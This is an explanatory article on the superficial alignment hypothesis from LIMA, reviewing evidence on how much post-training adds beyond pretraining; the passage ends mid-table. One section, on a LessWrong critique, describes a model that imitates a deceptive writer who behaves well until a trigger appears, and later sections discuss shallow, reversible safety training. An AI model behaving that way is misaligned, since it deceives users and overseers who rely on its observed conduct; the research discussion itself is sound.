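# The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: What It Says About Pretraining and How Its Meaning Has Changed

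## The hypothesis as LIMA stated it in 2023

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a large language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it how to present them to users. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous amount of ordinary text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), most of them at Meta, named the hypothesis and offered the first evidence for it in *LIMA*. LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", is also the name of the model they built.

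If the claim is true, anyone who has a strong pretrained model can turn it into a good assistant with little further training, and a developer who wants a more able model has to improve pretraining. If it is false, post-training can create abilities that a test of the pretrained model will miss. The question has become more pressing since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains in capability came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use. Earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

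### Training stages and the word "alignment"

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, whether or not the continuation is a useful answer. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. Examples like this make the hypothesis attractive because both models produced the fact, but only the post-trained one produced an answer that a user would want.

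The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers keep the next-token objective and continue training on prompts paired with the responses they want, so the model learns to imitate those responses token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is more complex. People compare the model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict which output people will prefer, and they then adjust the language model towards outputs that score well. These scores apply to whole responses, including bad ones the model should avoid.

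Zhou and colleagues use "alignment" for both methods, to mean fitting a model to tasks and to what users prefer. The hypothesis concerns alignment in this sense. In AI safety, the word usually has the stronger meaning of giving an AI the right goals. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) avoid the ambiguity by writing that developers "adapt" a model to a task, and they keep "alignment" only in the hypothesis's name.

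The idea appeared before it had this name, in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), where Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. They wrote that one way to think of the process is that it "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through careful prompting. They reasoned that the procedure could teach the model little compared with pretraining, because it used less than 2% as much compute and data. That argument weakens as this percentage grows, and Lambert reports that reinforcement learning now takes an increasing share of the compute behind leading models.

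### The definition and its parts

Zhou and colleagues defined the hypothesis as the claim that pretraining accounts "almost entirely" for a model's "knowledge and capabilities", and that what the model learns from alignment is the "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. As a corollary, they wrote that if the hypothesis holds and alignment is largely a matter of style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to "sufficiently tune" a base model.

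LIMA also states the hypothesis more loosely in its abstract and introduction. In the abstract, whose wording stayed the same in the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Zhou and colleagues concluded that "almost all knowledge" comes from pretraining. This version leaves out capabilities, which makes it easier to defend, since a thousand examples plainly cannot hold much of what a language model knows about the world. In the introduction, they hypothesised that alignment "can be a simple process" in which the model learns a "style or format".

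One good assistant made with light training is enough to show that alignment "can be" simple. The formal definition has no such hedge and describes what alignment teaches in general, so it covers the RLHF behind a commercial chatbot as much as SFT on a thousand examples. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. Lambert comes close to this position. He expects that light post-training only draws out what a base model already holds, but doubts that this is true of the compute-heavy post-training of frontier models.

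The definition and the corollary together make four claims, and evidence against one need not touch the others.

| Claim | Undefined terms | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge comes from pretraining | "knowledge", "almost entirely" | Post-training that adds many facts the base model lacks |
| Capabilities come from pretraining | "capabilities", "almost entirely" | A post-trained model that solves problems its base model cannot solve with any prompt or any practical number of attempts |
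| Alignment teaches which formats to use | "subdistribution of formats" | Gains in correctness between answers of the same format |
| A small set of examples is enough (the corollary) | "sufficiently", "rather small" | Performance that keeps rising well beyond a small set |

The hypothesis is hard to assess because its key terms are undefined. Suppose a base model solves a type of problem once in a hundred attempts, and after post-training solves it nearly every time. Whether the base model already had this ability or post-training created it depends on how strictly "capabilities" is defined. "Knowledge" is ambiguous in the same way, because a model may complete a fact in one phrasing and miss it in another. "Almost entirely" has no stated unit, and the answer might differ depending on whether it refers to facts, benchmark points or changed parameters.

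"Subdistribution of formats" is the hardest phrase to pin down. A base model can produce every kind of text in its training data, from forum quarrels to encyclopaedia entries. A subdistribution is a slice of that range, so the phrase implies that alignment picks out a slice and adds nothing to it. But it is unclear where format ends. When Zhou and colleagues wrote sample answers for their training set, they often acknowledged the question before answering it. They found in early trials that this consistent format generally improved performance, and guessed that it helps the model form a chain of thought, working through a problem in steps. If writing out the steps counts as format, then a format can make answers more accurate, and teaching a format can no longer be clearly separated from teaching a capability.

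Vergara-Browne and colleagues trace two problems in the later debate to this vagueness. First, supporters offered different kinds of evidence (that a few examples, a few changed parameters, or just a good prompt is enough) with no common measure for them. Second, critics took "capabilities" to imply that performance should level off after a little training, showed that on many tasks it does not, and judged the hypothesis incomplete. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a definition based on the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

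### The evidence in the paper

The experiment started from LLaMA 65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model. Zhou and colleagues assembled 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of instruction tasks. They chose varied prompts and kept the responses in a consistent style. They then trained the model on these examples using ordinary SFT, with no reinforcement learning.

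Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of five other systems on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of Alpaca that Zhou and colleagues had made by training the same base model, LLaMA 65B, on 52,000 examples. This last comparison is the most informative because both models had the same pretraining. However, the two datasets differed in quality as well as size, and the study did not test how 52,000 examples prepared as carefully as LIMA's 1,000 would have performed.

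To test the effect of quantity separately, the team trained a smaller LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on growing samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade its responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Scores stayed flat as the data grew up to 16-fold, while filtering the answers for quality and style raised them by half a point. The grading instructions weaken the flat scores as evidence. Under them, only a response that uses headings, bullet points or numbered lists can get a 6, and an insightful, complete answer with poor organisation gets a 5. The upper end of the scale therefore measures format, which a model should learn quickly if the hypothesis is right. All the added data also came from one source, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that variety and quality matter, rather than quantity alone.

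LIMA's most striking result was in conversation. None of its 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, yet it could hold a fairly coherent one, with 15 failures in 42 turns. When the team added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model, LLaMA, failures fell to 1 in 46 turns and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are surely too few to teach a model how conversation works, so LLaMA probably had most of the ability already. But the test covered only ten live conversations, which the team graded itself. Conversation is also an easy case for the hypothesis because the internet is full of it, so the result is a poor guide to skills that are rarer in pretraining text.

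### What success with few examples can prove

LIMA's success supports the corollary that a few examples are enough, at least for the sort of prompts in the test. It is much weaker evidence for the hypothesis that alignment teaches only format. If the hypothesis is true, a few examples should be enough, but they could be enough even if they also taught the model something more general, such as a way of tackling a type of question.

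*A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), which Zhou and colleagues cite for the corollary, points in that direction. Omer Levy worked on both that paper and LIMA. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of T5, an earlier language model, on 12 tasks with 32, 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. A few hundred examples helped a great deal on tasks that restrict the possible answers, such as multiple choice or finding a phrase in a passage. With 512 examples, an 800-million-parameter T5 beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tasks, though GPT-3 had no fine-tuning and saw at most 64 examples in its prompt.

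The results were different for questions that require recalling a fact. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, going from 32 examples to 2,048 changed the score by less than two points, while among the larger models, moving up one size roughly doubled it. In an example from Kirstain and colleagues, a model can name the capital of Micronesia unaided only if it saw the answer, Palikir, in training. Given four options, it can eliminate Rome and Tokyo and guess between the other two. They conjectured that a model can learn strategies such as elimination from small or medium datasets, but can't learn new facts from them unless the test repeats the training data.

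This supports the claim about knowledge well, but it supports the rest of the hypothesis less. Elimination is a way of reaching an answer, so it is hard to call it a format. A small set of examples also wasn't always enough. On SQuAD 2, a reading-comprehension task, the 800-million-parameter model scored 39.4 with 32 examples, 70.5 with 512 and 78.9 with 2,048, the largest number tried, so it was still improving.

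The hypothesis could also be true and its corollary false, because a format may be hard to learn. If users' preferences are subtle, a model could need a great many examples to match them even though all its knowledge came from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues partly guard against this by adding the condition that alignment is largely about style, but style can also be complicated.

The ratings also don't show whether a person preferred a response for its clear layout, friendly tone or correct answer. OpenAI's own results show that preference can differ greatly from stored knowledge. Its raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. Lambert similarly writes of LIMA that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but that these gains do not always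 carry over to harder capabilities. The comparison with GPT-4 is also hard to interpret because GPT-4 has a different base model. LIMA's losses could have come from weaker pretraining or the absence of RLHF, and we cannot determine which from the votes.

### The objection on LessWrong

In the LessWrong post *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critic treated the corollary as the testable part of the theory and argued that it is false. The critic considered the hypothesis vague, but reasoned that whatever it means, it must be false if the corollary is. This follows only if the hypothesis implies the corollary. A defender who thinks formats can be hard to learn could reject the corollary and keep the rest of the theory.

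Part of the critic's case was that LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 includes ties. LIMA won 18% of the comparisons outright, raters found neither response significantly better in 25%, and GPT-4 won the other 57%. Assuming that raters' preferences follow a normal distribution, the critic removed the ties and estimated that LIMA would win 29% of the time against GPT-4, 34% against Anthropic's Claude and 54% against DaVinci003. The critic also objected that the paper contains no standard benchmark. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, but Zhou and colleagues did not test the rival systems on them.

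The other part was theoretical. A base model has learned from writers of every sort, and it gives some probability to harmful and deceptive ones. A small set of good responses is equally consistent with a helpful writer and a deceptive one who behaves well until some trigger appears, so fine-tuning on that set cannot rule out the deceptive writer. The critic thought RLHF might, because it no longer trains the model purely to predict text. This argument has a gap as an objection to the corollary, because it doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. A million good responses would fit the deceptive writer just as well, so the argument, if it works, counts against SFT at any scale.

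A commenter called the point a non sequitur, since the hypothesis never promised to eliminate harmful responses. The critic conceded that "sufficiently" is undefined and that Zhou and colleagues may have had a modest standard in mind, perhaps safe responses 80% of the time. LIMA's results support the corollary at that standard, but not at the standard of a commercial product. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than such products and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often lead to a weak response.

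Another commenter objected to using "aligned" for both standards. To a developer, "99.7% aligned" could mean that 997 responses in 1,000 are good, but for someone worried about catastrophe it would have to mean a 99.7% chance that the model is safe on every input it will ever receive. LIMA provides no evidence about alignment in the second sense.

The replies about benchmarks were more favourable to the paper. One commenter thought human ratings were better than most benchmarks, which may leak into training data and often contain bad questions. Another pointed out that two of the tests the critic had asked for, MMLU and HellaSwag, measure capability, and that alignment training at the time did not improve such scores. If so, the missing benchmarks would have supported the hypothesis, which predicts similar scores before and after alignment. Zhou and colleagues would have needed to test LLaMA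 65B and LIMA on the same questions, with answers that can be marked right or wrong, but the paper contains no such comparison.

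## The first direct tests, 2023–2024

Two papers made the before-and-after comparison that LIMA lacked, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if alignment changes only style, a base model and its aligned version should choose almost all the same words, apart from stylistic ones. They found that the two mostly did, and took this as strong support for the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) reasoned that if the hypothesis were true, a model's scores should stop rising after a few training examples. They found that the scores kept rising, and called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

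The two findings are compatible, because changing a few words can make an answer right or wrong. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the methods.

### Comparing two models token by token

In Lin and colleagues' procedure, the aligned model first answers a prompt, always choosing its most probable next token. For each position in the answer, the researchers then give the base model the prompt and the part of the answer before that position, and rank all possible next tokens by the probability the base model assigns them. A position is "unshifted" if the aligned model's token ranks first, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

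One of their examples is the question of who created Superman. Llama-2-chat thanked the user for asking, named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and called them "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", it gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. Given the same text, the base model gave "writers" 58% and "artists" 13%, a disagreement that makes no real difference to the answer. Another token ranked between the two, so "artists" came third and the position counts as marginal.

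Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens from Llama-2-7b-chat were unshifted, meaning that the base model also ranked them first, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. Lin and colleagues also tested Vicuna-7b, which other developers had made from Llama-2, and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7b. They put the shifted share at 5–7% across the three pairs, but their conclusion gives 5–8%, which better fits the 7.8% of Llama tokens outside the top three. Most shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and the words that open a refusal or a safety warning. Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. The tuned and base models also disagreed less as the answer went on.

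### What agreement between tokens can prove

The main weakness of this test is that the base model receives the aligned model's text at every step, so it only has to continue a good answer. In the Superman example, both creators' names are already in the text when the base model ranks "artists". Many tokens are also easy to predict from the one before. For example, the models split "Siegel" into "Sie" and "gel", and almost any language model can supply the second half. The disagreement may also fade partly because a longer prefix gives the base model more help. The results are still fairly good evidence that the base model has the relevant knowledge, but they don't show that it could reach the answer alone.

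The percentages also give every token equal weight. Llama-2-7b-chat's answers averaged 247 words, so a shifted share of 7.8% is roughly 20 tokens per answer, and one may be enough to change the outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such "forking tokens" by taking an answer from GPT-3.5, substituting likely alternatives at each position, and generating the rest many times. On one question about films, the correct actress remained the most likely final answer until the 34th token, after which the model settled on the wrong one. Some forking tokens were just punctuation marks.

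A token that Lin and colleagues would class as marginal can also determine whether an answer is right. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) includes a GSM8K problem in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its count. When the researchers reduced the model's bias towards common tokens, "invited", which had previously ranked second or third, replaced the comma and the model reached the right answer.

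*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tested how much a few tokens matter. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The base model wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, but wherever the two models' predictions differed enough, the team took the next token from the trained model. With one trained version, replacing about 4% of tokens raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Replacing 5% of tokens in the trained model's solutions with the base model's choices lowered the trained model's accuracy to about 8%. With a more strongly trained version, it took more replacements, about 8% of tokens, to raise the base model's accuracy from 8% to over 44%.

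This result undermines the inference that a change is superficial because it affects few tokens. At the positions where the models differed most, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues' categories would therefore count most of these positions as unshifted or marginal, even though the choices there could multiply accuracy several times. The same fact gives the hypothesis some support, since most of the right tokens were already plausible choices for the base model. It lacked a reliable way to choose them, which the trained model supplied in the experiment.

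*Nudging* (2024) extended Lin and colleagues' method to models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that aligned models differed from their base models more often where the base model was uncertain. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used the method to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and found that supervised fine-tuning shifted many more tokens.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied the method to a 32-billion-parameter model that writes long chains of thought. Its disagreement with a 1.5-billion-parameter base model fell to about 20% of tokens early in the answer, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. They concluded that reasoning is less superficial than instruction-following. The difference in size doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because a small reasoning model with similar training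 agreed with the large one throughout. The disagreements clustered at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait" and "perhaps". Because "wait" often begins a check of the previous step, we can't tell from the word alone whether training has changed the style or the reasoning.

### Replacing training with a prompt

Lin and colleagues predicted from their token analysis that, if alignment mostly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style should work without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens before the user's question. These consist of general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, followed by three sample questions with carefully styled answers. One answer is a polite refusal to help torture a friend who stole money, and another lists types of renewable energy. The answers typically open with a greeting, and two give numbered points.

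GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated safety on a separate set of prompts. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral-7b averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the official tuned version. Llama-2-70b also beat its tuned version, 4.74 to 4.67, but the weaker Llama-2-7b scored lower than its tuned version, 4.33 to 4.47. People who compared responses for Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b called more than 70% of the comparisons ties. In the rest, they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model.

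These scores depend heavily on the style of the examples in the prompt. Llama-2-7b averaged only 3.18 with ordinary examples in a plain style. URIAL therefore supports the claim that a base model can learn an assistant's manner from very little, but it provides less evidence about harder skills. Lin and colleagues wrote that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still need training.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's answer to a question and its reply to a follow-up, each out of 10. The tuned version of each model had a higher average score than the base model with URIAL. URIAL scored higher on the first answer for only two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had already used.

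| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned model | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL does poorly on follow-up questions partly because its three examples contain none. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though its tuned version scored 7.73. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30. Fine-tuning on more examples kept raising scores up to 4,000 examples, even on follow-up questions, though the training data contained none.

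Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from its settings for generating text, which always select the most probable token and penalise repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answer, against 7.00 with the full prompt. This makes URIAL's prompt look less important, but it supports the hypothesis, since the base model could answer reasonably well without the examples.

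Prompting shows only the minimum a base model can do. URIAL's successes are therefore evidence for the hypothesis, but its failures may only mean that nobody has found a better prompt. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) prompted base models with examples and rough hints about an answer's content. Their responses were as similar to those of aligned models as the aligned models' responses were to each other. But the hints revealed part of the answer, much as the prefix does in the token test.

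### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra and colleagues tested a stronger version of the hypothesis than the one in LIMA. They attributed three claims to it: that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, that post-training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities, and that a small number of examples can "saturate" performance on a task. LIMA's wording is "almost entirely" rather than "entirely", and "sufficiently tune" rather than "saturate". If a model learns a single new fact in post-training, that refutes "entirely" but not "almost entirely". Likewise, a model can be sufficiently tuned for its purpose even if more data would still improve it, which is why Vergara-Browne and colleagues later made a target score part of their definition.

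Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data for one task at a time, then tested them on benchmarks. The tasks were GSM8K mathematics, coding, following detailed instructions, and multi-hop questions, which require combining two facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly according to a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. A larger b means a flatter curve. For Llama-3-8B, b was 7.66 on mathematics, so ten times as many examples multiplied accuracy by about 1.35. On coding, b was 23.43, and the same increase multiplied accuracy by only 1.10.

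A power law has no plateau, so these results count against the claim that a small set saturates performance. They count less strongly against LIMA's claim that a small set can "sufficiently" tune a model, particularly for coding, where most of the achievable gain came early. The power law also can't hold indefinitely, because the mathematics curve would pass 100% accuracy at around 280,000 examples. The curves for different models on the same task did not cross, so fine-tuning did not let a weaker base model overtake a stronger one, which fits the hypothesis's emphasis on pretraining.

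To find out what the extra examples taught, the researchers had GPT-4o check each wrong answer for formatting and reasoning errors. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set (7,500 examples for mathematics). This is the most direct evidence in the paper against the claim that alignment teaches only formats, because the models' accuracy kept rising after they had learned the format. The extra examples could have taught the models to reason better or made them use existing skills more consistently, and the result does not show which.

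The team also compared training on LIMA's data with training on an equal amount of task data. Llama-3-8B answered 14.7% of GSM8K problems correctly after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' responses using LIMA's judging instructions, it chose the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's 0.24%. A judge can evidently prefer a chatbot for its manner even when most of its answers are wrong. This weakens LIMA's main evidence more than it weakens the hypothesis. The problem did not appear in every task. On multi-hop questions, the judge favoured the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

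The comparison also counts against the corollary if "a rather small set" means any good general-purpose set. The comparison is weaker evidence that 1,000 mathematics examples created a new capability. Raghavendra and colleagues gave the models no worked examples in the prompt, to isolate the effect of training. The experiment did not measure how well the base model would have done with a prompt like URIAL's, or with many attempts at each problem.

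### Teaching a model new facts

To test the claim about knowledge, Raghavendra and colleagues built Facts100, a set of 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. Each event has a direct question, such as which artist had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023 (Miley Cyrus), and a multi-hop question, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version first trained to answer older multi-hop questions step by step. They gave each model the new facts either by fine-tuning it on the direct questions and answers or by putting the relevant event in the prompt.

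| How the model received the new facts | Base model: direct | Base model: multi-hop | Reasoning-trained model: direct | Reasoning-trained model: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| In the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

The rise from 8% to 65% on direct questions refutes the claim that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining. It doesn't refute LIMA's claim of "almost entirely", since 100 facts are a tiny addition to what a language model knows. Fine-tuning also used the same direct questions, and Kirstain and colleagues had already allowed that a small dataset can teach facts when the test repeats that data. The multi-hop questions are a better test because the model had to use a new fact in a question it had not seen.

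On those questions, the reasoning-trained model did much better than the base model even when both had the event in the prompt, so post-training had improved how the model used information. That is hard to describe as a change of format. But some of the gain looks like elicitation. The reasoning-trained model answered 32% of the direct questions before receiving any of the new facts, so it must have been guessing better or drawing on knowledge that the base model failed to use. In a further test with the event in the prompt, training the base model on LIMA's general chat data raised its multi-hop score from 34% to 48%, which is more than a third of the improvement from the specialised reasoning training.

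## How the claim was extended to safety and reasoning, 2024–2026

The multi-hop results of Raghavendra and colleagues were hard to describe as learning a "format". From 2024, researchers who built on the hypothesis mostly stopped using that word. They kept the idea that post-training draws on abilities a model already has, but changed their account of what it teaches. In safety research, they said it teaches a model when to refuse, and in mathematics, how to work through a problem. By 2025 the broader idea was called elicitation.

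### Safety training as a choice between answering and refusing

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, start from a model that can carry out harmful requests. They hypothesise that safety training teaches it to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and gives it a standard way to refuse. On their project page, they wrote that safety alignment "should teach" this choice, which could be read as advice to developers. In the 2026 version of the paper, they wrote "teaches", which makes it a claim that evidence could refute.

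The safety version of the claim keeps LIMA's picture of a capable model that learns to select among things it can already do, but the model now selects whether to refuse a request instead of selecting a format. A refusal has a recognisable style, but deciding which requests deserve one requires judging their content. The safety version is also narrower because it doesn't cover where a model's knowledge comes from in general, so it could be true even if LIMA's claim is false.

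Li and Kim found that when safety-trained models received harmful requests, their internal states were closer to those that accompany refusal than to those that accompany compliance. They also traced safety behaviour to about 1.3% of a model's units. They accept that such evidence is necessary for their hypothesis but doesn't prove it. A small share of units, like a small share of tokens, can still make a large difference to what a model does.

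*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers switched off the model components that mattered most for reasoning. The model became much worse at reasoning tasks but refused almost as reliably as before, and they concluded that current safety alignment is largely superficial. By "superficial" they meant that refusals don't depend on reasoning, whereas LIMA meant that a model has little to learn from alignment. A model might need a million examples to learn a habit of refusing that involves no reasoning, so evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other.

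LIMA treated superficiality as an advantage because it made a good assistant cheap to build, but safety researchers have since treated it as a fault. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) connects LIMA's hypothesis with safety training that acts mainly on the start of a response. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) blamed methods that rely on a model to learn safety reasoning on its own, and proposed giving it an explicit signal. If that works, superficiality is a feature of current methods, whereas LIMA's definition describes alignment in general.

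There is also evidence that safety training goes deeper than a model's behaviour suggests. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that later fine-tuning can reverse alignment, but that a previously aligned model relearns it faster than it first learned it. The earlier training must therefore have left a trace. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds the evidence compatible with shallow alignment in some models and settings, but not enough to establish that post-training affects only style.

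### Reasoning from 800 examples

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied LIMA's idea to mathematics in *LIMO*. They proposed that a few examples can bring out sophisticated reasoning if the model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and the examples show in detail how to use it.

The team began with tens of millions of problems. They discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve within four attempts, then kept those that a stronger reasoning model solved only one to three times in 32. Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote solutions to the remaining 2,125 problems, and the team selected the best 800. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these raised its score from 16.5% to 63.3% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 95.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training the original model on larger datasets gave lower scores on AIME 2024: 50.2% with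 114,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and 6.5%, below its original score, with 100,000 solutions of a more conventional kind.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, obtained a similar result by training the same model on 1,000 problems with solutions from Google's Gemini. The trained model scored 50% on AIME 2024, and training on the full pool of 59,000 examples added little.

Like LIMA, LIMO relies on pretraining and a small dataset, but its examples teach methods of reasoning rather than formats, and it limits the claim to subjects the model already knows thoroughly. This makes the claim more plausible but harder to refute, because if 800 examples fail, a defender can say the model lacked the knowledge. A good check is to give the same examples to a model with weaker pretraining. According to AI Paper Delta's summary of *LIMO*, the older Qwen1.5-32B scored only 9.2% on AIME 2024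 after the same training.

Both studies, however, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so the results don't show how much of its latent ability came from pretraining. The examples also drew on much larger training runs, such as that of DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning on millions of samples. And fine-tuning could achieve more with more than a thousand examples. Muennighoff and colleagues report that a model of the same size scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples.

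### Why a chain of reasoning is hard to call a format

The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents s1 as consistent with LIMA's hypothesis. But a long chain of reasoning helps determine the answer as well as present it, because the model generates each step using the steps before it.

Muennighoff and colleagues demonstrated this by preventing their model from ending its reasoning and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the question and found three. On AIME 2024, this raised the model's score from 50% to 57% without further training. Words such as "wait" had been ambiguous in the earlier token comparisons, but here adding the word made more answers correct.

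Yet the models may have learned something close to a style from their examples. Ye and colleagues ranked solutions by length and by the frequency of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". In s1's training set, only 53.6% of the solutions were correct according to the team's own grader, so the model can't have benefited mainly from seeing right answers. It probably learned to write at length, consider alternatives and check its work, which is both a manner of writing and a way of solving problems.

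### Lambert's case for elicitation

Lambert defends elicitation without the rest of LIMA's hypothesis in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He compares a language model to a Formula 1 car. A team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, then improves the aerodynamics and other systems over the season. The best teams gain more from these improvements than from a new chassis. Post-training can likewise produce most of the visible progress, though its potential depends on the base model.

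He therefore agrees with LIMA that post-training extracts and amplifies what is in the base model, but he rejects the word "superficial". Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out a full chain of thought and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which he considers far from superficial. He also rejects the lesson that little data is enough, and says the industry norm for excellent instruction tuning is roughly a million prompts. He has the same reservation about LIMO.

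Lambert's main evidence is the efficiency of reinforcement learning. Developers once used millions of worked solutions to teach models mathematics, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gives much better results. He infers that the ability was already latent. This is plausible, but the number of problems understates the amount of training, because the model makes many attempts at each problem and learns from how they are graded.

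Lambert's view is also hard to test. He grants that post-training can teach new skills, citing Raghavendra and colleagues, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new and often safer to assume that it was in the pretraining data. Under that assumption, almost any improvement will look like elicitation. He is more cautious about frontier models in his book.

### A line between elicitation and creation

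In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget, such as a fixed number of attempts. They count training as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and as creation if it enlarges the set.

The budget is essential because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost every sequence of tokens, including the text of any proof. If any nonzero probability counted as an ability, a base model would already have every ability and post-training could never create one.

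Li and Liu use a standard result about reinforcement learning to show how elicitation can look like creation. Developers often reward good responses while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. Let p₀(y) be the base model's probability of giving response y, R(y) the reward for that response, and β the strength of the penalty. The ideal trained model then gives y the probability

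q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Training of this kind multiplies the base model's existing odds of giving a right answer. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1, those odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that was right once in a thousand attempts would then be right about 96% of the time. Its benchmark score would rise sharply, although the base model could already find the answer with enough attempts. If the base model's chance had been one in 10³⁰, the same factor would make no practical difference, and the model would never have produced a right answer to learn from.

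Li and Liu distinguish four cases:

| The behaviour in the base model | What improvement requires | Elicitation or creation |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary use | Examples or rewards that make it more consistent | Elicitation |
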